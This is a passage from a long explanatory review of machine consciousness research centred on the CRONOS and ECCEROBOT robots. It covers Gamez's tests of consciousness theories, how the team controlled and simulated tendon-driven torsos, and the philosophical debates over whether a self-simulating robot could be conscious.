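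The theories were also far from proven. Gamez cites one piece of evidence for Tononi's theory, a 2007 study that recorded electrical activity from eight places on people's heads. In one band of fast brain waves, the researchers found significantly more integration when the people were conscious. This supports a link between integration and consciousness in people, but eight recording sites give a very rough picture of a brain.

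Gamez reports several objections to Φ from the neuroscientist Anil Seth and colleagues. They showed how to design simple networks with as high a Φ as you like. They also found that Φ for a system of two linked oscillators could take almost any value, even infinity, depending on the units of measurement. And because Φ depended on a system's connections and not on its activity, it could not distinguish a conscious brain from an unconscious one.

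Tononi's theory also implies that the two copying units are slightly conscious. Gamez mentions a similar argument by Michael Herzog and colleagues that fewer than ten neurons could meet the requirements of many of the other influential theories. You can accept that such tiny systems are conscious, or take this as a sign that the theories have left something out.

Tononi has since changed his theory in a way that undermines the prediction for this network. The 2004 version could treat simulated neurons as the elements of a system. Later versions require the elements to be physical things that affect one another, so the theory has to be applied to the computer that runs the simulation. When one simulated neuron excites another, the processor reads some numbers from memory and writes others back. The simulated neurons may be densely connected, but the computer's transistors are connected in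 a quite different pattern.

Gamez ran his analysis on two ordinary desktop computers. According to the current version of Tononi's theory, such machines would experience almost nothing, even if they perfectly simulated a human brain. The theory also now gives a Φ of zero to any system in which influence runs only one way, such as the pair in which B copies A and A ignores B. A defender of this version would therefore reject both the network's Φ of 103 and the claim that 91 of its simulated neurons were conscious.

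The method doesn't depend on Tononi being right. Gamez wanted to produce predictions precise enough to prove wrong, and he hoped that researchers would eventually compare them with reports from people and from robots that could talk. A brain scan could show whether people report only what is happening in the parts of the brain that a theory links to consciousness. If they regularly report something else, that is evidence against the theory and its predictions for machines.

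### Did Gamez test Holland's self-model?

Holland's argument is about a robot that tries out actions on a simulation of its own body. In the eye-movement experiment, however, SIMNOS stood in for the real robot, and the network moved SIMNOS's eye much as it would have moved the eye of CRONOS. When the network imagined looking somewhere else, it used the links it had learned between eye positions and patches of colour, rather than running SIMNOS to find out what would happen.

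Gamez considered whether the network contained the kind of internal model Holland had in mind. Several layers tracked where the eye was pointing, and he thought these might count as one "in an extremely limited sense". These layers contained no information about the robot's arms, its spine or the weight of anything it might pick up.

His analysis covered the network's neurons but not the physics program that simulated the body. To analyse that program in the same way, someone would first have to decide what to count as its elements, since it has bones and springs instead of neurons, and the result might well depend on that choice. So even if one of the three theories is correct and the eye-movement network had some faint experience of red, that would not show that SIMNOS was conscious when it swung a simulated arm at a simulated bottle.

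## What did ECCEROBOT achieve, and what became of its consciousness aim?

ECCEROBOT gave Holland and his partners three more years to work on two problems left over from CRONOS, which were controlling a springy body and building a simulation that could predict what the body would do. They built four torsos, each more complicated than the last, and matched a simulated arm to a real one with an average error of about two degrees. But they did not test their control methods on a full-size torso, and their main publications report no experiment on consciousness.

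The ECCEROBOT team divided the project's three goals (building the robot, controlling it and giving it human-like cognitive features) into five objectives, and stated on the project's website how they would show that they had met each one. They would demonstrate three robots, publish papers on control and cognition, and run the last robot with a single control system that switched between methods to suit the task. They would also compare the last robot's abilities with a conventional robot's. According to CORDIS, the comparison would be with the EU's RobotCub project, which produced iCub, a robot the size of a three-year-old child.

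### Four torsos

The fullest account of the results is by Wittmeier, Alessandro and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Anthropomimetic Robotics*. Its 17 authors came from all five partner organisations and included Holland and Knight. They describe four torsos:

| Torso | Date | Main changes | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCE1 | Reworked from CRONOS by 2010 | Two different shoulders and new electronics | Motor positions, but no tendon forces or joint angles in 2010 |
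| ECCE2 | 2010 | More complex head and neck | None of the planned sensors |
| ECCE3 | 2011 | More complex spine | A force sensor for every tendon |
| ECCE4 | After ECCE3 | Detailed spine and shoulders, 54 motors and a mobile base | Force, current and position sensors for every motor, but none for joint angles |

The Science Museum Group catalogues CRONOS and ECCE1 as one object, which fits the team's own descriptions. Marques and colleagues describe ECCE1 as a reworked CRONOS, and Wittmeier and colleagues as a refurbished one with added sensors. Evans-Pughe mentioned a "clone" of CRONOS taking shape in Munich in early 2009, but nothing in the later papers suggests that ECCE1 was this copy. The museum therefore has the robot from the consciousness project, presumably with the team's changes for ECCEROBOT.

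One of those changes allowed a direct comparison between a human-like shoulder and a conventionally engineered one. ECCE1's left shoulder had a shoulder blade and collarbone like a person's, while its right shoulder had three ordinary hinges at right angles. A person's upper arm can rise only about 90 degrees from their side before it meets an arch of bone, so the shoulder blade has to turn for the arm to go higher. ECCE4 had a full copy of the human shoulder arrangement, which can move in six independent ways.

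Friction was ECCE1's main mechanical problem. Its joints were stiff, and the tendons rubbed against the body as they moved. The team built a small test rig with Teflon on the rubbing surfaces and better, more powerful motors, and the rig moved acceptably smoothly even under load. They then confirmed the result on another full-size structure, the ECCEROBOT Design Study. A hot motor might also have softened the plastic bone that held it, but Marques and colleagues had not seen this happen.

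The team met the first goal and built one more torso than they had promised. But ECCE2 had no sensors for tension or position, although Marques and colleagues had expected it to measure both and to be the first robot in the series to provide experimental performance data. It moved by following muscle commands that the researchers had written in advance.

### Why two springy tendons are hard to control

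A hypothetical elbow shows the problem. The forearm is level, and we can ignore its weight. One tendon bends the elbow and another straightens it, and both pull 2 cm from the joint's axis. Each tendon contains a spring whose tension rises by 10 newtons (N) for every centimetre it stretches.

Tendons can pull but not push, so the turning force on the joint, or torque, depends on the difference between their tensions:

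torque = 0.02 m × (bending tension − straightening tension)

If both tendons pull with 30 N, the torque is zero and the forearm stays still. A 100 g weight in the hand, 20 cm from the elbow, pulls down with about 1 N and produces a torque of 0.2 newton metres. The forearm sinks, stretching the bending tendon and relaxing the straightening one, until their tensions differ by 10 N. This happens at 35 N and 25 N, when each spring has changed length by 5 mm. At 2 cm from the axis, 5 mm corresponds to a turn of about 14 degrees, so the hand has dropped by almost 5 cm.

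Neither motor has moved, so if the robot only measures motor positions, its readings are the same as before and it can't detect that its hand is in the wrong place. To detect the change, it needs a sensor at the joint, or force sensors on the tendons and a good enough model to work out the angle from their readings. It can then lift the hand back by winding in 5 mm of the bending tendon and letting out 5 mm of the other.

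Tightening both tendons in advance doesn't help. If each starts at 40 N, they settle at 45 N and 35 N, and the forearm still sinks 14 degrees. If each starts at only 4 N, the straightening tendon goes slack before the forearm has finished sinking. Only one spring then resists the load, and the forearm sinks about 17 degrees. A slack line can also get tangled.

This elbow is much simpler than a real torso. Some of ECCE4's muscles crossed more than one joint, and its tendons wrapped around bones, so their leverage changed as the joints turned. The team also had no suitable angle sensor for ball-and-socket joints such as the shoulder. They hoped to calculate the body's position from its motor sensors, which would require an accurate model of the body.

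### A puller and a follower

Different pairs of tendon tensions can produce the same torque. The invented elbow can hold its weight with 35 N and 25 N or with 12 N and 2 N, but the lower pair strains the motors much less. *Biologically Inspired Control of a Compliant Anthropomimetic Robot*, by Potkonjak, Svetozarevic and colleagues, presents a control method that exploits this. One motor, the "puller", moves the joint, while the other, the "follower", keeps just enough tension in the opposing tendon to stop it going slack.

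The difficulty comes when the motors swap roles. For example, the bending motor pulls first to swing the forearm up, then the straightening motor pulls to brake it to a stop. The swap makes the tensions oscillate, and a tendon may briefly go slack. A high follower tension reduces the oscillation but wastes energy, so the researchers kept the tension low during ordinary movement and raised it only around each swap.

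Wittmeier and colleagues describe the method's results for one joint as satisfactory. In a system with seven joints, movements at one joint disturbed the others, and the effects of gravity and inertia changed with the arm's position. The researchers got satisfactory results again only after they added a correction for gravity and a controller that could tolerate errors in its model. In one example, two hinged joints followed their planned movements while the arm picked up a 200 g object.

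Even then, the method could not handle ball-and-socket joints or muscles that cross several joints. These features helped make ECCEROBOT's body human-like, so the method solved the problem only for a simpler robot than the one the team had built.

### Fitting a simulated body to a real one

Holland originally planned for the robot to predict its movements with a simulation of itself, and ECCEROBOT's engineers developed this idea much further. In 2010 Marques and colleagues described a new simulator, ECCEOS, which used Bullet, an open-source physics engine. Papers from 2011 onwards describe a simulator called Caliper, also based on Bullet.

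In *Physics-based Modeling of an Anthropomimetic Robot*, Wittmeier, Jäntsch and colleagues used Caliper to simulate a test rig with a ball-and-socket shoulder, a hinged elbow and 11 muscles. They intended to use the simulation as an internal model for controlling the robot. The hand-made bones had no design files, so the engineers worked from photographs and 25 laser scans. They estimated the weight of each bone from its volume and simplified the shapes, as the CRONOS team had done for SIMNOS. They also had to measure how the screwdriver motors behaved, because the motors had no data sheets.

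The engineers found that the simulated motors and springs worked well when tested separately, but the complete simulated arm did not. When they gave the real and simulated rigs the same tendon settings, the elbow angles differed by an average of 32.9 degrees and the shoulder angles by 35.7 degrees. For a straight arm 60 cm long, that shoulder error would put the hand about 37 cm from its predicted position.

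The simulation could not guide a robot with errors this large. Wittmeier, Gaschler and colleagues (2012), in *Calibration of a Physics-Based Model of an Anthropomimetic Robot using Evolution Strategies*, point out that this kind of control depends on an accurate model. Their solution was to let a computer adjust the simulation by a process similar to natural selection:

1. They put the real arm in 15 positions, and recorded the tendon settings and the joint angles. Infrared cameras measured the angles from outside the robot.
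2. They chose nine numbers to adjust for each muscle: the positions of its two ends (three numbers each), the starting length of its line, the stiffness of its spring and the radius of the spindle that wound the line. With 11 muscles, this made 99 numbers.
3. The computer made 36 variants of the simulated arm in each generation, by slightly changing the numbers in the best ones so far.
4. It gave each variant the recorded tendon settings and measured how far its joint angles were from the real ones.
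5. It kept the six best variants and repeated the process for 250 generations.

The average error fell to 1.9 degrees at the elbow and 2.5 degrees at the shoulder. On positions that the computer had not used for fitting, the errors were 1.9 and 2.0 degrees. For the 60 cm arm, a shoulder error of 2 degrees moves the hand by only about 2 cm.

This is the best evidence from either project that engineers can match a simulated body to a springy, hand-made one, but it is limited. The researchers produced the new positions by choosing tendon settings halfway between neighbouring ones they had already used, so the test did not move the arm far from earlier positions. They also measured the arm only at rest, and a simulation can predict where an arm will stop but still be wrong about the path it takes. The rig also had 11 muscles, while ECCE4 had 54 motors.

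The result also raises doubt about the accuracy of SIMNOS, which the CRONOS team had based on measurements of the robot. The engineers had based the first version of the simulated arm on measurements too, and it was wrong by more than 30 degrees. SIMNOS may have been more accurate, but its lifelike movement doesn't show that it was.

### Searching through simulated movements

A poster by Diamond, Holland and colleagues (2010), *GPU-Powered Control of a Compliant Humanoid Robot*, shows how the team planned to use such a simulation to choose actions. Sensors in the robot's body would keep its simulated body up to date, while a camera built a detailed three-dimensional model of the surroundings. The computer would combine the two in one simulated world, try a different set of muscle commands in each of several copies of that world, and send the best set to the real robot.

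This is much the same as functional imagination on CRONOS, but with a search through many movements at once. The researchers planned to run all the copies faster than real time by using graphics processors, which can do many similar calculations at the same time. The poster describes the method but doesn't report how well it worked or how fast the simulation ran.

Some results came later, in *Bio-inspired approaches to the control and modelling of an anthropomimetic robot*, the doctoral thesis of Alan Diamond, who worked with Holland at Sussex. Diamond built a stable, real-time simulation of a complete ECCEROBOT torso with 55 muscles and 88 degrees of freedom. He also proposed a controller that would use the simulation to plan movements and make up for delays. Sensor readings describe the body as it was a moment ago, so the controller would run the simulation forward from the last reading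 to estimate where the body is now.

Diamond tested the delay correction with a second copy of the simulation standing in for the real robot. The controller performed significantly better with the correction, if the correction was the right size. Without it, the controller failed rapidly as the simulation became less accurate. These tests show that prediction can help control a complicated springy body. But the simulated stand-in had only the errors that Diamond chose to introduce, and a physical torso would have had others that nobody had chosen or measured.

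### Learning from movement

The team also tried methods in which the controller learned from movement and needed less information from the engineers. The Zurich researchers' method starts with random twitches, an idea they took from how people and animals twitch in their sleep. They built a real pendulum with four muscles and a camera underneath to follow its tip. Each muscle twitched separately, and the system recorded which way the tip moved. It learned, for example, that two of the muscles moved the tip one way along an axis and the other two moved it back. To reach a target, it activated the appropriate muscles, measured how far the tip had missed, and adjusted the strength of the pull.

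Diamond's thesis project used trial and error to teach a simulation of ECCE2 to reach for a bottle. The learning program activated muscles in groups, as brains also seem to do, because controlling each muscle separately at every moment would have given it far too many possibilities. The researchers gave it some rough movements to start with, and it received a reward when the hand touched the bottle or slowed down near it. After training, the hand hit the bottle in 76% of trials with the bottle in a random position, though it did worse with high targets and could rarely slow down enough to grasp anything.

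In the thesis, Diamond found that combinations of just 13 muscle patterns could reproduce the learned movements quite accurately. When the program built its movements from these patterns, it learned the same task faster and better. But it had not learned how its arm worked in general. It did worse at other reaching tasks, and the less they resembled the original task, the worse it did.

The table shows what the researchers tested each method on:

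| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the force of one muscle | Real muscle | Rose from 2 N to 40 N in about a third of a second, then stayed within about 0.24 N on average |
| Puller and follower | One joint, then a system of seven | Satisfactory after corrections, but unsuitable for ball-and-socket joints |
| Calculating the force needed from every muscle | Simulated arm with 11 muscles | Joint angles closely followed the planned movement |
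| Learning from twitches | Real pendulum with four muscles, 25 targets | Error generally fell with practice |
| Learning with muscle groups | Simulated ECCE2 torso | Struck the target in 76% of trials |
| Reusing stored movements, then correcting the error | Simulated arm with seven hinges and 14 muscles | Final error under 1 mm in each direction |

The simulated arm that gave the under-1 mm result had no ball-and-socket joints and no muscles that crossed more than one joint, so it was a much easier test than the one that gave the 76% result. In general, the methods did best on the simplest bodies.

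None of the tests used a full-size physical torso. Wittmeier and colleagues say they could not evaluate their methods on the full-size robot because it lacked sensors, such as those for joint angles. They also report no single control system that combined the methods, although this was one of the project's objectives. So the team met the second goal only in part. They showed that several methods could work on part of the problem and built the tools to study the rest, but they did not show that any method could control the robot they set out to control.

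### Anthrob and Roboy

The Munich engineers responded by building a simpler robot. In 2013, Jäntsch, Wittmeier and colleagues wrote in *Anthrob* that robots with human-like muscles and skeletons, including the ECCEROBOT torsos and a series from the University of Tokyo, had failed to provide the "desired new insights" into control. They blamed the robots' complexity and lack of sensors. This is a serious criticism from people who had worked on ECCEROBOT, and the same EU grant had helped to pay for their new robot. But they were judging control, not whether such a body could help to make a robot conscious.

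They gave two main reasons for the failure. The robot lacked suitable sensors, so a controller could not follow its movements and correct them. Advanced controllers also need an accurate model of the body, which was not available for the hand-made ECCE robots. The calibrated test rig had partly overcome the second problem, but only for a single arm.

Anthrob was also a single arm, about two-thirds the size of a man's, with 13 muscles. The engineers designed it on a computer and made most of it with a 3D printer, so they had an exact digital copy of each bone from the start. They put force sensors on the shoulder and elbow muscles and an angle sensor in the elbow. They still had no suitable angle sensor for the shoulder, so they tracked that joint with infrared cameras outside the robot.

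They made the body less human so that it would be easier to control. They fixed the shoulder blade in place, gave the forearm one bone instead of two, and used two motors to open and close all the fingers together. But they kept the ball-and-socket shoulder, the springy tendons and a biceps that crossed both the shoulder and the elbow, because they considered these essential to a robot of this kind.

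The simpler design soon gave results on a physical robot. In a separate test, described in *Computed Muscle Control for an Anthropomimetic Elbow Joint*, Jäntsch, Wittmeier and colleagues controlled Anthrob's elbow with two opposing muscles. They first moved the elbow by hand four times while the computer recorded the tendon lengths, which showed how each tendon's leverage changed with the joint angle, including where the triceps wrapped around the bone. The controller then calculated the required torque and the smallest tendon forces that would produce it, while keeping the tension in both tendons above 2 N so that neither went slack.

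The elbow bent from about 11 degrees to 92 degrees, and most of the movement took about a second. When something pushed against the arm, it gave way to about 57 degrees, then returned once the push stopped. A springy robot is supposed to yield like this when a person bumps into it, then carry on. The test was also the simplest possible version of the problem, with one hinge and two muscles. Jäntsch and colleagues wrote that nobody yet had a controller for this class of robot that could be extended to a full body, or even to several joints.

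A springy body makes it harder to put the hand in an exact place, but it can also make approximate movements easier. In another test, the engineers gave three of Anthrob's muscles new positions all at once, without planning the arm's path. The forearm still moved smoothly and came to rest, because the springs absorbed small errors in timing.

In March 2013, Rolf Pfeifer's laboratory in Zurich, a former ECCEROBOT partner, presented Roboy, which extended the approach to a whole child-sized body with printed bones and motor-driven tendons. Both robots continued the body design from Holland and Knight's work, but not Holland's attempt to build a conscious machine.

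### What became of the consciousness aim?

By the time ECCEROBOT began, consciousness was no longer among its official goals, although Holland still meant to return to it after the project. The EU description set the more modest aim that the robot should begin to "cognise the world in a human-like way".

Marques and colleagues argue that a human-like body might help with this because the robot would interact with objects more as people do and would need a control system more like a brain. Both would affect what the robot learned about its surroundings, and so how it thought about them. This keeps part of Holland's earlier argument, that a human-like mind may need a human-like body, but leaves out the claim that the robot's model of itself might be conscious. The paper cites an earlier chapter by Holland, Knight and Newcombe on machine consciousness, but only for the design of CRONOS and for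 the point that the human body has to cope with a hostile and unpredictable environment.

The team could not properly test even this narrower idea without a robot that could handle objects, so the third goal depended on the second. If ECCE4 couldn't reliably pick up a cup, nobody could find out whether it learned about cups as a person does. The closest thing to a cognitive result in the 2013 account is the pendulum that learned from its own twitches which muscles to pull to move in a given direction. Wittmeier and colleagues report no test of the torso's cognitive abilities and no comparison with iCub.

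They also had a different reason for building human-like robots, which was to understand how people control their bodies and how the body itself makes some of that control unnecessary. They thought they had "barely scratched the real potential" of the approach, but they meant its potential for research on movement. They don't discuss consciousness in their account. The Technical University of Munich's *Embodied Cognition in a Compliantly Engineered Robot* lists 11 papers, published between 2010 and 2015, from the university's part of the project. Their titles are all about robots, simulations and control, and none mentions consciousness.

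It therefore seems very likely that nobody ran an experiment on consciousness as part of ECCEROBOT. Gamez had applied three theories to a network that moved SIMNOS's eye, but the ECCEROBOT team published no similar analysis of their much better simulations of the robot's body. Their failure to control a full-size torso is not evidence that a self-simulating robot can't be conscious, because they never built the robot that Holland's argument describes. That robot would have chosen its actions by running an accurate simulation of its whole body in its real surroundings. Diamond's controller came closest to this design, but in the tests he reported, both the robot and its model of itself were simulations.

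## Would a working self-simulation be enough for consciousness?

If the engineering had worked, Holland would have the robot his argument describes. When CRONOS looked at a bottle, SIMNOS and its simulated room would match the real robot and room to within a centimetre. The robot would try thirty swings of its simulated arm, pick the best one and knock the bottle over, and it could do this sort of thing all day without an engineer's help. There would still be several reasons to doubt that it was conscious, some much easier to answer than others.

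### Simulated weather and simulated bodies

Geraint Rees gave Evans-Pughe one of these reasons. Supercomputers run very detailed simulations of the weather, but "no-one actually thinks the weather is IN the computer", so why would a computer running a model of consciousness be conscious? Rees did not rule it out and called the question difficult.

The philosopher John Searle made the same point in 1980, writing that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) turn it into a general test in *From Maps to Metabolism*. A storm consists of moving air and moisture, while a weather simulation consists of voltages in silicon. A more detailed simulation gives a better forecast but never becomes a storm. They argue that a simulation of consciousness, however detailed, is likewise a different physical process from consciousness.

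The comparison doesn't quite fit CRONOS, because a weather computer has no effect on the storm it simulates. SIMNOS would help to move the real arm, so changing the stiffness of a simulated spring would change where the real hand landed. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a summary of his theory, defines a self-model as a model of the system that is running it, and a weather simulation is not a model of the computer it runs on.

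This reply shows that SIMNOS would help control a real body, but not that doing so involves any experience. Few people would call a car conscious, though Evans-Pughe points out that its electronic ignition has a crude internal representation of the world and that the car reports on its own state with warning lights.

A better reply is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A pocket calculator simulated on a laptop does real sums, and consciousness might be more like arithmetic than like rain. If Metzinger is right, the self that people experience is already the content of a model, so a robot's self-model would be the same kind of thing. But this reply will persuade only someone who already accepts Metzinger's theory of people.

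Bishop and Nasuto would object even to the calculator, because they think that what a machine computes depends on how people interpret it. Their simplest example is an electronic gate that puts out 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise puts out 0. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 5 volts means "false", and its wiring doesn't determine which interpretation is right. They conclude that consciousness can't depend on computation alone, because an observer has to decide what the computation is.

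They don't think a robot body helps. A camera turns light into numbers, a program turns those numbers into other numbers, and motors turn the results into force. In their view, the program has no more contact with the world than it would without a body.

Bishop and Nasuto also discuss a reply by Kanai, who wrote in 2026: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." One voltage in a circuit affects the next whatever people call them. This seems right about CRONOS, since you could swap the labels "true" and "false" throughout its computer and the arm would still hit the bottle. Bishop and Nasuto answer that Kanai still has to pick out which patterns of cause and effect matter, and that any such pattern is an abstraction. But metabolism, their own candidate for the basis of consciousness, is also a pattern, shared by bacteria and whales. If they can pick out that pattern without making it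 unreal, Kanai can do the same with patterns of cause and effect.

The reply that SIMNOS helps to control a real body has another problem. Marques and Holland often tested robot imagination without a physical robot, by running one simulation inside another. Suppose SIMNOS is conscious while connected to CRONOS, and someone then connects it to a perfect simulation of CRONOS instead. Every calculation inside the self-model stays the same. If the real body was essential, the consciousness disappears anyway. If it wasn't, SIMNOS's part in controlling a real body can't be what answers Rees. Holland's *Forget the Bat* (2020) lists the possible consciousness of a "wholly virtual system" among the problems that need more thought.

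### Why would a self-model feel like anything?

Even if SIMNOS is the right kind of process, the hard problem remains. Holland gives good reasons for a robot to have a self-model, but no one has explained why running one should come with experience.

There is good evidence that self-models affect what people feel. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, describes Ramachandran's experiments on patients who had lost an arm but still felt it, some of them as paralysed. A patient put his good hand into a box beside a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the missing hand would have been, and then tried to move both hands together. With mirrors like this, Ramachandran could make patients feel the missing arm move. Since there was no arm to feel, the brain's model of the arm is the obvious explanation.

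But all these patients were already conscious, so the experiments show that a self-model can affect what a conscious person experiences, not that it makes anyone conscious.

Metzinger also says that parts of a person's self-model can be active and useful while remaining unconscious. His example is the mirror system, which simulates other people's actions as we watch them. In his theory, a part of the self-model is conscious only while the brain includes it in its single overall model of the world. On this view, running a model of the body isn't enough for consciousness, even in a human brain.

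It's hard to say what makes perception conscious. Rees told Evans-Pughe that his group had linked brain activity at very early stages of processing to conscious perception, and activity at late stages to unconscious perception. He concluded that something other than location in the brain must separate the two.

Another researcher, John Taylor, tried to explain experience through prediction, using a model of attention that Aleksander and colleagues discuss in their collective review. When Taylor's system shifts its attention, it predicts what it is about to perceive. Taylor suggested that this prediction gives people the sense that their perceptions belong to them. The reviewers asked why it would, since people also experience complete surprises as their own. They also asked what would prevent a complicated thermostat from having the same design. Both questions apply to CRONOS, which would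 predict what it was about to see but might still feel nothing.

The neuroscientist Wolf Singer made a similar point to Evans-Pughe. Engineers can build a machine that shows a red light when it "feels" there is a problem and a green one when it has found a solution, but whether it really feels anything is a separate question.

Holland proposed that researchers stop asking that question and treat machine consciousness as engineering. *Forget the Bat* takes its title from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat and whose work is the source of the usual definition of phenomenal consciousness. According to the paper, this idea has held the field back, and so has the tendency to treat living things as fundamentally different from other physical systems.

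This proposal is practical because engineers can test whether a robot imagines or pays attention. But it changes the aim. Researchers who set Nagel's question aside can't then claim to have built a machine that experiences something, because that claim answers that question.

### The case for functionalism

Functionalists have a more direct reply to the hard problem. They hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so anything with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. They draw a different lesson from Gamez's example of replacing a person's neurons with chips. They argue that you would still remember your childhood and enjoy wine after the operation, and that it would be very strange if your experience had faded without your noticing.

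They can also point out that their opponents face the same hard problem. Someone who asks why a self-model should feel like anything can equally ask why a brain, or a metabolism, should. If we accept that brains are conscious without being able to explain how, the lack of an explanation for robots isn't much of a reason to think they can't be.

Fitz (2025) defends functionalism in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that consciousness is a "functional property" of computational systems that can perceive their own perceiving, whatever they are made of. Much of the paper resembles Holland's view. Fitz describes the self as a simplified model that the body uses to control itself, and says that minds appear when a system can represent itself as a single agent.

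But Fitz suggests that consciousness comes from communication between models, not from modelling alone. In this theory, many small models, each with a partial view of the world, exchange imperfect predictions until they converge on a shared description, much as witnesses to a car crash might compare notes until they agree on what happened. Fitz uses Jeff Hawkins's idea that thousands of small columns in the human cortex each build a model of the world, and that the self is the consensus among them.

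A fully working CRONOS would probably fail this test. Engineers wrote SIMNOS as a single model, so its description of the body didn't come from an exchange between many partial models. Fitz's own theory is also at an early stage. Fitz plans to put a network of small learning models into a very simple simulated world, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and see whether a shared model of the network itself appears. The paper doesn't report any results.

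Functionalism therefore supports part of Holland's case. If it is true, being made of motors and silicon doesn't prevent CRONOS from being conscious. But a functionalist still has to say which organisation makes a system conscious, and it need not be one that includes a simulated body.

### Does a conscious robot have to be alive?

Some critics think no change to a robot's program would make it conscious, because the obstacle is the kind of thing a robot is. Tom Ziemke, one of the researchers behind the blindfolded Khepera, argued this in the chapter *What's Life Got To Do With It?*. Your body heals its own cuts and replaces its own cells, but someone had to mend CRONOS's fingers when they broke. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis" for the way living things continually produce and maintain themselves.

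Ziemke thinks a sense of self grows out of this process. Aleksander and colleagues quote him as saying that "the way an organism constructs itself also shapes the way it constructs its self". He combines this idea with Damasio's account of how the brain maps the state of the body. He also warns against assuming that a robot is like an animal inside just because it behaves like one.

The review agrees that researchers had paid too little attention to biology, but it finds a difficulty in the argument. If consciousness requires autopoiesis, and nothing that people build can become autopoietic, then nobody can build a conscious machine except out of living material. Yet Maturana and Varela said that autopoiesis depends on organisation, not on any particular material, so it's unclear why a machine could never have it. Ziemke wrote the review with eight others, although each chapter had a single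 reviewer.

In 2026, Bishop and Nasuto restated the argument from life. They say hunger matters to an animal because the animal has to eat to stay alive, whereas a robot has nothing at stake and its designers have to decide what counts as good or bad for it. They call a machine a "tin-can robot" if its parts and controller come from an engineer instead of from its own activity. CRONOS would be one, despite its human-like shoulder. On this view, Holland and Knight should have copied the human body's metabolism.

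Giving CRONOS a low-battery signal and programming it to look for a socket wouldn't satisfy Bishop and Nasuto. The robot would behave as if running out of power mattered to it, but its parts would still come from a workshop, and an engineer would have chosen the goal.

Bishop and Nasuto don't think that adding living tissue is enough either. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot and connected it to rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto say that the system showed no sign of understanding or independent agency, and conclude that this was because it lacked the metabolism of a whole organism. But the cultured neurons also lacked the organisation of a whole brain, so a functionalist could explain the result just as well.

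Bishop and Nasuto's most ambitious argument is mathematical. The biologist Robert Rosen described an organism as a system in which the activity of the whole produces and maintains every part. They report that Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie proved that a system either has this property or lacks it, and that adding mechanical parts cannot produce it gradually.

Even if the proof separates organisms from machines, it doesn't show that only organisms can be conscious, because it is about how systems produce their parts and not about experience. Bishop and Nasuto connect the two by treating consciousness as an intrinsic property of living organisation. This seems to commit them either to saying that bacteria are at least slightly conscious or to adding a further condition. The hard problem also remains, because a bacterium could have a great deal at stake without feeling anything.

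Bishop and Nasuto also report an objection by Chrisley that may offer the best defence of SIMNOS, though it means giving up the claim that a self-model is enough for consciousness. Chrisley argues that computation might be an essential part of some combination that is enough, just as a McLaren can win a Grand Prix but only with a skilled driver and a good pit crew. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone would account for any consciousness, and that "computation" is only our description of them. Even so, a physical robot running SIMNOS could be part of such a combination.

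None of this rules out artificial consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto allow that an artificial system might be conscious if it had the right kind of self-maintaining organisation. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* similarly argues that conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or living thing.

### Does SIMNOS meet Metzinger's conditions?

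Holland relied on Metzinger more than on any other philosopher, so it matters whether the finished robot would satisfy Metzinger's theory. The *Précis* discusses six conditions for conscious representation. The first three, which Gamez applied to his network, together give only the bare presence of a world. The right-hand column below applies Metzinger's descriptions to Holland's design.

| Condition | What it requires | A fully working CRONOS |
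|---|---|---|
| Globality | The information belongs to one overall model of the world, and many abilities can use it at once | Partly: planning and movement would share one simulated world |
| Presentationality | The contents appear as happening now | Unclear: an up-to-date model need not involve any experience of "now" |
| Transparency | Attention can't reach the earlier processing that produced the contents | Doubtful, for the reasons below |
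| Convolved holism | Wholes contain smaller wholes, as a scene contains a body and a body contains a hand | Yes, in the structure of the simulation |
| Dynamicity | The contents include change and duration | The simulation changes over time, but may not represent duration as such |
| Perspectivalness | The world model centres on a self | Yes, in the sense that the simulated world contains one simulated body that acts |

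Transparency is the condition Holland used in his argument. When you look at a cup, you can attend to its colour and shape but not to the visual processing that produced them. Metzinger thinks that transparency comes in degrees. If you stare at a line drawing of a cube, it will seem to flip so that the back becomes the front, and for a moment you may notice that your mind is interpreting the lines. Conscious thoughts are usually opaque, his word for the opposite of transparent, because you know you are thinking.

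SIMNOS has no access to the calculations that produce a simulated cup, but it can't attend to the cup either. Someone looking through a very clean window sees the view without noticing the glass. A physics engine is more like a brick on the windowsill, which doesn't notice the glass however clean or dirty it is. The engine doesn't mistake its model for the world, because it can't take the model to be anything at all.

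Metzinger's statement that "unconscious representations are neither transparent nor opaque" supports this conclusion. On his view, only a representation that is already conscious can be transparent, so Holland can't use transparency to show that SIMNOS is conscious. Metzinger asks whether this makes his own account circular, and connects his answer to transparency's role in making experience subjective. Circularity is a bigger problem for Holland's argument, because it treats transparency as a step towards consciousness.

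Metzinger also gives the self-model a different role than Holland did. He says that if a system already meets the other conditions for experience, adding a transparent self-model will give it the experience of being someone. He also thinks people can be conscious without any sense of self, for example in some spiritual experiences and severe psychiatric disorders. So in his theory a self-model is neither sufficient for consciousness nor always necessary. Evans-Pughe was therefore simplifying when she included Metzinger among those who think a conscious agent needs an internal model of itself.

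SIMNOS may not even be a complete self-model by Metzinger's standards. He distinguishes simulating a system's visible behaviour from "emulating" it, which also means modelling its hidden information processing, and says that a self-modelling system both simulates and emulates itself. SIMNOS could show where the arm would go, but it didn't model the program that chose between the swings.

Holland's emphasis on imagination causes another difficulty, because the robot must distinguish imagined bottles from real ones. Its model of an imagined swing would therefore be opaque in Metzinger's terms, like a thought you know to be a thought. The model that tracks the body's current position is a better candidate for transparency, but it is the part of Holland's design that involves the least imagination.

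Engineers could try to fill some of these gaps, for example by giving the robot an attention system that could pick out the simulated cup or hand but could never examine the physics calculations. The robot would then have something much closer to the function Metzinger describes. That would still leave the hard problem of whether it also had experience.

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) says that advanced robots could have transparent states, and that any robot with a "phenomenally transparent body model" would identify with whatever the model contained. If the model represented damage as bad, the robot would experience the damage as happening to itself. The word "phenomenally" means that the model is already conscious.

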